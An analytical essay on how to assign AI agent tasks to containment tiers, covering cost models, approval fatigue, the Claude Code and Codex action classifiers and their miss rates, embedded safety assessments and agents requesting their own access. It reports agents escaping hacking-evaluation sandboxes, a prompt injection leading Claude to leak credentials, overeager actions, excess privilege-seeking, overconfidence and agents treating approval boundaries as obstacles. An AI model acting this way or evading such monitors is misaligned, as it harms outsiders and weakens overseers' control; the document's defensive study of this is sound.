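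The security work that began at Anthropic in April took about 150 product engineers off their usual projects, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal by early summer. At $400,000 per engineer per year, two months of this work by 150 people would cost about $10 million. After the July discoveries, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

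Emergency pauses like these are more disruptive than a strong tier normally is. OpenAI had not yet established which workloads were dangerous, so it stopped harmless ones too, over-containing some of its research while it sorted the rest. A company that had already assigned its workloads to tiers could have stopped only the dangerous ones. Much of the disruption therefore resulted from earlier under-containment.

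Monitoring gives a better idea of the continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used for inference (running a trained model), though the figure varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. At 20%, monitoring a job that uses $100 of computing power costs $20, the same as c in the worked example. Monitoring a training run with $10 million of inference costs $2 million, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much expected loss. A run of that size with a capable model and real tools could plausibly meet this test, but an extra 20% would be too much to spend on summarizing a large batch of documents with no network access.

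OpenAI has nevertheless stopped trying to pick out only the risky work to monitor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. This choice fits the arithmetic of the 100,000 jobs. OpenAI's earlier ranking had missed the evaluation that caused the most harm, and monitoring every job is cheaper when sorting misses too many dangerous ones.

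Restrictions can also cause harm. While responding to the break-in, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack data, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used a Chinese model on their own machines instead. According to the SANS Institute, AI helped them reconstruct the events in about a day, when such work once took three or four. A team without a second model ready might have lost those extra days during an attack. An isolation tier that cut off a security team's agent from its logs would have the same effect as these model refusals.

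People also find ways around controls that obstruct their work, as the military users in JASON's report did. If a developer runs the agent outside the sandbox because the sandbox is slow, the company pays for the strong tier but gets less protection than the weak one would have given.

### When the average misleads

The decision rule compares average costs, which works well for frequent losses that the company can afford. It works badly for rare disasters, partly because a company that estimates L from its own records is likely to get the wrong value.

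Suppose 99 out of 100 containment failures cost $100,000 and the other one costs $190 million. The average is about $2 million, as in the worked example. But a company that has had 20 failures has an 82% chance of never having seen a large one, so it would probably estimate L at $100,000. Sorting the 100,000 jobs would then seem the cheapest policy, at about $350,000 a year. The true expected cost of sorting would still be $5.2 million, nearly all of it from a kind of failure the company has never seen.

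Averages also don't distinguish many separate losses from one enormous one. With the strong tier for every job, 100 dangerous jobs a year and a 1% failure rate lead to an average of one failure a year. If the failures are independent, the losses will mostly come separately. But if one flaw opens the tier to every agent at once, the company might have no failures for 99 years and then lose $2 million on each of 100 jobs in the same week, for a total of $200 million. The average is $2 million a year in both cases.

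Recent failures look more like the second case. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by one partner, and four of the seven runs hit the same target. OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries to one another, so agents that had found nothing could join in. Operators can limit this by splitting jobs between separate systems that have different credentials and, where possible, different kinds of barrier.

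A company that couldn't survive the large loss should decide how much risk of ruin it will accept before it looks for the cheapest policy. With the mixture of losses above, and assuming failures are independent, the chance of at least one $190 million loss in a year is about 9.5% if every job runs in the weak tier, 2.5% with sorting, and 1% if every job runs in the strong tier. If the owners will accept no more than 2%, they can't use sorting, even if c rises to $200 and sorting becomes by far the cheapest policy on average.

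This approach could put every task in the top tier, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any agent with a network connection. At the SANS discussion, Martin warned organisations against writing their strategy in a panic and against assuming that unusual circumstances will recur. An assessor should therefore have to describe how the loss could happen, given the agent's abilities, its access and the systems it could reach if the sandbox failed. The assessor would struggle to do this for a summariser running a weak model in a sealed sandbox, but could have done it for ExploitGym, whose agents were good at hacking and could reach other companies' systems if they had an internet connection.

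Outsiders bear some of the largest losses, as they did in the Beijing SARS accident. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its evaluations, and the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package had never agreed to take part in a test. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of a $2 million loss and the operator counts only its own share, the threshold for using the strong tier rises from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 900. The average job in the worked example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, would then go in the weak tier. The operator would save $20 on each job and leave other people with an extra expected loss of $162. Legal liability could make the operator count that loss, but only if the victims can discover who caused it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't known they were victims.

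## Who should estimate the risk?

A team that wants an agent to do a task has a reason to underestimate the risk, because it gains from a quick start and a convenient sandbox while the rest of the company bears most of the loss from an accident. In the previous section's example, a team that paid the strong tier's extra $20 but bore only a hundredth of the loss would use that tier only if the chance of danger were above 1 in 90, rather than 1 in 9,000.

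The estimator could be the user, the team that wants the task done, a central security or safety group, an automatic classifier, an outside assessor or the state. These candidates differ in what they know, what they gain from a low estimate, how fast they work and whether they are held accountable for their errors. The next section considers the agent itself as the estimator.

### Users and approval fatigue

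A permission prompt makes the user estimate the risk. Users have some advantages here, since they know what they asked for, can answer in seconds, and often suffer from their own mistakes. But they approve nearly every prompt, so they may not be weighing the risk each time. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts when Anthropic first reported the figure, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%.

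Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering the same kind of question many times. Nearly every prompt concerns something harmless, such as running a test, so users get used to answering yes and stop reading. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a practice environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because most requests probably deserve approval.

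The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert than usual.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off at least some permission prompts, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's account of its containment. Interrupting works if the user notices a problem in time, but it doesn't help if the first bad command deletes a database.

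Users are more critical of larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections are surely because of the plan's quality rather than its risk. Still, users are more likely to think about an isolation tier they choose once, at the start of a task, than about each of a hundred prompts along the way.

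### How auto mode judges an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic made this mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked, because read-only tools change nothing and the developer can review the edits later. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

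The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes everything the agent wrote in its own words, so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where most prompt injections arrive. The classifier must work out what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a code repository doesn't authorise deleting branches from the shared server.

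The check has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again with written reasoning and may allow it. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

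| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes further than the user would approve. The 17% miss rate in the table corresponds to the 83% catch rate in the previous section, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

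The second stage reduces needless blocks to about one in 250 actions but increases misses. That trade-off is reasonable for a product people use all day but poor for choosing a sandbox. If the rates for single actions also held for whole tasks, sorting the previous section's 100,000 jobs would cost about $5.1 million with both stages and $3.4 million with the quick filter alone, compared with $4.0 million for putting every job in the strong tier.

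The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any harm that nobody noticed. All the sessions took place inside Anthropic, whose engineers may use agents differently from other people. The tests also provide little evidence about a model that deliberately disguises a harmful action.

They also don't cover a user who passes on an attacker's instructions, as an employee did in Anthropic's February exercise, because the classifier normally treats the user's words as authority. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should refuse even when the user asks for them.

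Auto mode still did far better than the 1,053 testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. Those commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than overeager actions, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have given the two modes different work.

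The classifier is also fast. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. But a classifier can't be held accountable for its errors. The database migration is a high-stakes change to a production system, and Anthropic still tells users to review such changes themselves.

### The team that wants the task done

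The team that requests a task usually knows the most about it, including which database is live, which backup works and what a normal run looks like. But it also wants the task to go ahead, and even an honest team tends to picture the task going as planned, because it made the plan.

In Liu and colleagues' framework, organisations score their own agents, and third-party validation is one of the controls for the top tier. An outsider therefore checks only agents the organisation has already rated high-risk. If a team scores its agent too low, it also avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake. Random checks of agents in the lower tiers would address this problem with little extra work.

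### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

A central group doesn't share any one team's deadline, and it can compare tasks from across the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, consists of leaders from different parts of the company and oversees its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, the group approves threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. It also recommends what kind of safeguards to use and how strong they should be. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

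The group therefore estimates the risk, and the leadership chooses the protection. Leaving the choice to the leadership makes some sense, because somebody has to weigh safety against the company's other goals and answer for the decision. But the leaders are also under the most pressure to release the model. They would find it harder to ignore the group's advice if every rejected recommendation went to the board committee with written reasons.

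A central group can't examine thousands of tasks a day, so it has to write rules for whole classes of work. A mistake in a rule then affects every task in the class. OpenAI made a central judgement of this kind when it ranked its own workloads, and the ranking left its hacking evaluations with too little monitoring. Central groups avoid the bias of a single team but can still share the company's blind spots.

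### Embedded assessments

Outside assessors used to see little of how AI developers worked. Apollo Research, a British safety company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research would gain work if assessors had wider access, but the break-in supports its argument because the main model involved was never meant for release.

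After that incident, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add their own terms.

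| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
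| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about its training | The internals of models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's staff will be there for six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

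The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Now OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish.

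The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, the board's Safety and Security Committee would learn of them because it gets the unredacted report, but the public would not.

OpenAI's protocol for the assessments also covers conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest, which gives the company some influence over who assesses it.

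Goodfire is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Critics say the assessors still can't see enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

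OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair defence of a pilot. But assessors work inside a company to learn things that nobody thought to put in a document, and a list of approved contacts makes that less likely.

These assessments may improve the numbers that go into assigning a task to a tier, such as how likely a model is to misbehave and how often a monitor would notice, but they won't assign the tier themselves. In an earlier project, for example, Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo Research's invented attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. The findings also have to influence decisions. Apollo Research's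 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight with the developer.

### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The state knows little about individual tasks, but it can compel people to make an estimate and punish them for a dishonest one. The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it presumes to be high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must meet requirements such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

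Article 6 of the Act lets a provider, usually the company that develops the system, judge that a system on the list isn't high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
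- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so an agent that ranks job applicants by their personal traits would not qualify for the exemption, though one that files applications by date might.

The provider has to document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market or into use, and give the document to national authorities if they ask. The Act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. Authorities can investigate a system they suspect is high-risk, order the provider to comply with the rules, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

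These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed that providers who exempt their own systems should no longer have to register them, though they would still have to write the assessment. Registration matters because an authority can't ask for the assessment of a system it doesn't know about. Anyone who relies on the exemption should check whether these changes have become law.

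Under Article 6, the company that wants to sell the system estimates its risk, and the state checks the estimate afterwards. This is fast and uses the company's knowledge, but it relies on the threat of an investigation in place of an independent estimator. It also fits agents poorly. Liu and colleagues note that the Act dates from before agents were common, and its list mainly covers harm to people's safety and rights. A retailer's database migration probably isn't on the list, even if it could ruin the retailer. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which would normally include a developer's hacking tests.

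### Separating the estimator from the requester

The main argument for separating the estimator from the requester is that a team that wants its task to run will more often rate the risk too low than too high. A neutral estimator will also make mistakes, but in both directions. A company can't correct the team's bias by asking it to try harder, since the team may sincerely believe its estimate. Separation also makes the requester explain the task to someone else, which can reveal unchecked assumptions. NIH's review committees have worked this way for decades.

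Opponents reply that outsiders lack context. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it tried a version of auto mode's classifier that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An estimator without context may therefore be safe but get in the way of legitimate work.

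But more information didn't always help. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's own messages and the results of its tools. Anthropic thinks the way the agent presented its work influenced the classifier's decision. This suggests that a human estimator, too, should get the requester's facts but not the requester's argument for a low rating. On a form, the requester could list which records the agent can change, say whether anyone has restored the backup, and describe what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed. The requester's team should give its own view of the risk only after the estimator has recorded one.

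The other objection is that outsiders slow the work. This rules out sending every task to an outside body, since many agent jobs finish in minutes and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. The objection is much weaker for a migration that a company has planned for months, because a day's review adds little. Outsiders can also review the rules and a sample of past decisions without delaying anyone.

A separate estimator can be biased in the opposite direction. Security staff are blamed for a breach but seldom for work that never happened, so they have a reason to contain agents too strictly. A company can counter this by recording the problems each strict decision causes, such as delays and abandoned tasks, and reviewing them along with the accidents.

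### Two estimates, with the stricter one binding

A company could use the requester's knowledge and still check the requester's estimate by requiring a second estimate and applying the stronger of the two tiers. Suppose both estimators are as accurate as the previous section's classifier, which missed 17% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 2.9% of dangerous jobs (0.17 × 0.17) but wrongly flag 9.75% of harmless ones. The total cost of sorting the 100,000 jobs falls from $5.2 million to about $2.7 million, so sorting becomes cheaper than putting every job in the strong tier.

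Real estimators may not be independent. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If either a tester or auto mode could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If the second estimator in the worked example caught just 5% of the first one's misses, the total cost would still be about $5.1 million.

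A second estimate helps most when the second estimator is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Two classifiers built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and so are two engineers from the same team. A better pair would be the requesting team, which knows the job, and a security engineer, who knows how sandboxes fail. Each should record an estimate before seeing the other's, because a second estimator who starts from the first answer tends to stay close to it.

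The rule also needs an appeals process, or containment will become stricter each time one of the two estimators is overcautious. The requester shouldn't decide appeals. A central group could decide them, giving written reasons whenever it allows a weaker tier. It could also use the disagreements to find which questions its scoring scheme handles poorly.

Few tasks need all of this. A classifier alone can assign the document summariser to a tier, and the bug-fixer too if the company sets a minimum tier for agents that can reach real passwords. The migration should get two human estimates. The central group should estimate the risk of the hacking test, and an outside assessor should test the barriers from time to time, because people outside the company would suffer much of the possible damage.

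| Estimator | Knowledge | Gain from a low estimate | Speed | Answers for errors? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows the goal, but may not understand the commands | Fewer interruptions | Seconds, with falling attention | Often suffers the loss | Approving whole plans |
| Requesting team | Knows the task best | An earlier start and fewer restrictions | Minutes to hours | Partly, as others share the loss | Supplying facts and one of two estimates |
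| Central group | Knows the threats and the company's other tasks | Little directly, but shares the company's goals | Hours to weeks | Yes, to the leadership or board | Setting rules and deciding appeals |
| Classifier | Sees only the information the operator supplies | None itself, though its seller may gain | Seconds or less | No, so its operator must | Sorting large numbers of routine tasks |
| Outside assessor | Knows other companies, but sees only what this one allows | Possibly future access or work | Weeks to months | Mainly through its reputation | Testing barriers and auditing estimates |
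| State | Knows broad categories of risk | Little directly, though it may want to attract industry | Months to years | To voters and courts | Setting minimums and penalties |

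## Can an agent be trusted to request its own tier?

Coding agents already ask for weaker containment many times a day, usually for a single exception such as running one command outside the sandbox. A request for a whole tier would raise the same problem, since it would also come from an agent that is sandboxed because nobody fully trusts it.

### How Codex and Claude Code ask

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts without network access and can change files only in its working folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. To do anything beyond this, it has to request approval for the particular action. The request normally goes to the user, who can instead send it to a reviewer, a second Codex agent that only allows or refuses such actions.

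OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action under review, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can gather missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does. It can allow actions of low or medium risk, needs enough authorisation from the user to allow high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

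After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It has to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Claude Code has a similar request. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Anthropic's documentation says that the approver depends on the mode the user has chosen:

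| Claude Code mode | Who decides whether the command leaves the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic file edits | The user |
| Auto mode | A classifier |
| Don't ask | Nobody, and Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, and the command runs |

The user can also set a standing rule that allows all commands of a certain kind, so that matching commands can leave the sandbox without a prompt. A strict setting prevents the agent from asking to run commands outside the sandbox, though commands that the user or administrator has exempted in advance can still run there.

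Codex's automatic reviewer reads the agent's updates and the results of its tools, while Claude Code's classifier receives neither. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether the project contains any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's belief that nothing will be lost.

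*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly every request was reasonable or that the reviewer was careless. OpenAI's tests on invented cases are more informative. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds. However, OpenAI was testing its own product. Its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, so the company doesn't describe the system as a guarantee.

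### A design with no exceptions

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, where Claude worked as an ordinary user and did not know it was in a sandbox. Claude Code, by contrast, has a more privileged program outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can lead that program to run a command without protection. Cowork had no such program, so neither the agent nor an attacker could get a command run outside the sandbox this way.

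A person could still widen the boundary by sharing another folder or adding a connector. Office workers can make that choice more easily than they can judge a shell command, because they know what is in their folders.

Anthropic moved the main program and the local connectors out of the virtual machine, so the machine's limits now cover only the code that the agent runs.

A boundary without exceptions suits jobs whose needs an operator can list in advance. The document summariser needs only its documents, and an agent in a hacking test has no good reason to ask for access outside the test environment. Such a boundary suits the bug-fixing agent less well, because nobody knows at the start which packages the fix will require.

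### Why let an agent ask at all?

An operator who doesn't let an agent request access has to grant it in advance, and people tend to grant far too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. In another analysis it cites, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site, had more permission than they needed.

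Making too many requests has the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch Codex to full access or write very broad rules. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write.

The agent also learns things during a task that nobody knew beforehand. For example, it may discover that a package is missing only when a test fails. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude then lists the network addresses its next command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, those addresses are open only while that command runs. An operator choosing a tier at the start would have had to open them for the whole session.

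These are good reasons to let an agent say what it needs, but weaker reasons to believe its claims about what is safe. The agent may misjudge the task, someone may have deceived it, or it may want the access for its own ends.

### When the agent misjudges the task

An agent that chooses its own tier has to judge what could go wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of whether a model can predict its own success.

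In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. They asked a separate copy of each model to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work. The copies could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
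|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. All three models predicted success rates at least twice their actual rates, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

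When Kaddour and colleagues asked the copies to look for bugs instead of checking that the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that the copies rated at least 70% likely to be right fell from 72% to 45%. Asking several models helped much less. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction about 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. If an operator asks a second model to confirm the first one's request, the second may therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

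In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models act on such estimates. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and let it decline any contract. They picked contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of completing each one. Every model still predicted success more than half the time after seeing its earlier failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given those predictions, so the main fault was in the predictions.

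The same researchers also asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of longer tasks. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, confidence usually fell instead, but by about as much on successes as on failures. In both experiments, only a minority of models became better at telling success from failure. An operator shouldn't assume that an agent halfway through a task can predict its success better than it could at the start.

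Failure is also different from harm. An agent can fail without damaging anything, or finish the job and leak a password on the way. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested judgements of risk directly, using 328 simulated cases in which an agent had done something dangerous. They asked models three things about each case:

- When they described the action in general terms and asked whether it was risky, every model said yes more than 98% of the time.
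- When they showed the full record of the agent's work, models recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases.
- When they put the model in the agent's place just before the dangerous step, it acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

The last figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the test used cases where agents had already gone wrong. Every case was also risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored perfectly on the first two questions. The models are now old, but the gap between judging and acting didn't shrink in the more capable models of the time. A practical remedy is to have a separate copy of the same model review each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe behaviour from 18% to 80%. Codex also divides the work between an agent that acts and a separate reviewer.

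Newer models still take more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that also found substantial excess access.

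An honest but fallible agent's assurance that a job is routine may not justify using a weaker tier. In the worked example about costs, one job in 1,000 is dangerous, and the strong tier pays for itself if the chance of danger is above 1 in 9,000. Suppose the agent recognises 78% of dangerous jobs, the average in Tang and colleagues' second test, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it calls a job routine, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 4,300, so the strong tier is still worth its cost. If it flags the job, the chance rises to about 1 in 65, and the strong tier is worth up to about $2,800.

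### When someone has deceived the agent

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a prompt led Claude to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and it consisted mostly of plausible setup steps.

Suppose Claude had been required to name the tier it needed before starting. An honest request would have described a routine setup job that had to read some files and make one outgoing connection. A reviewer would have found that the request matched the user's instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same as Claude.

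The prompt could also have affected other agents. After the exercise, staff shared it on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the conversation so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Better planning helps against some deceptions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent write its whole plan, including the tool each step requires, before it reads anything from outside. The agent then gets only the tool for the current step. A web page can still corrupt the text the agent passes along, but it can't add a step or give the agent another tool. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system that works out which operations the user's task implies and is meant to block every other one, whatever the agent's reason for attempting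 it. For example, if an injected instruction changes the recipient of a payment, the payment no longer matches the task, so the system should block it.

Neither method would have stopped the February prompt, because the theft was part of the task the user had submitted. Only limits that apply regardless of a request's purpose would have worked.

### When the agent wants something else

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what happens when one party knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different actions. The informed party can send any message without penalty, and the other can't check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that such messages can at best place the fact within a broad range. The further the two parties' interests diverge, the fewer ranges the messages can distinguish, and beyond a certain point they carry no information.

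Suppose a task's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The operator wants the strength of containment to equal the risk, while the agent wants it 10 points lower because weaker containment makes the work easier. Each party's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its preferred strength. The operator can't believe exact numbers from the agent, because if it did, the agent would report a risk of 50 as 40.

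Two vaguer messages do work. If the agent says "below 70", the operator sets the containment at 35, the middle of that range. If it says "above 70", the operator sets it at 85. With a risk of exactly 70, the agent would like a strength of 60, which is 25 points from either setting. With any lower risk it prefers 35, and with any higher risk it prefers 85, so it has no reason to lie. The 10-point gap between the risk and the strength the agent wants is too large for a third range. If the gap were 1 point, there could be seven ranges, and at 25 points or more the operator would learn nothing from the agent's message.

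The operator learns more from "above 70", which leaves 30 points of uncertainty, than from "below 70", which leaves 70. So when an agent is known to prefer weak containment, its request for strong containment is more informative than a request for weak containment.

An agent can have such a preference without a secret plan. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Codex's main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". Anthropic lists a model with a goal of its own among the four causes of dangerous actions that auto mode is meant to block. When it introduced the mode, the company said that it tests every model for this but didn't see it in practice.

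Crawford and Sobel's model fits agents imperfectly. It assumes that the sender knows the truth, which the experiments on overconfidence contradict. It also assumes that both sides know the gap between their interests, which nobody can measure for a new AI model. An operator who doesn't know whether the gap is 1 point or 30 can't tell how informative an unchecked request is, and has good reason to give it little weight.

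### Do audits and penalties work on a model?

Audits keep many people honest by making false statements expensive. If someone would gain £1,000 from a false claim and has a one in ten chance of being caught, they lose money on average when the penalty is above £10,000.

A model has no savings or career to lose. Its memory of a task often ends with the session, so a later penalty teaches it nothing unless the operator puts the lesson in its instructions or retrains it. Barkan and colleagues' contract game offers some evidence of how models respond to losses that are still in their context. Several models, especially the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, accepted fewer contracts as their failures accumulated and earned more as a result, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Because the stakes were only $1, the game reveals little about a model that strongly pursues another goal.

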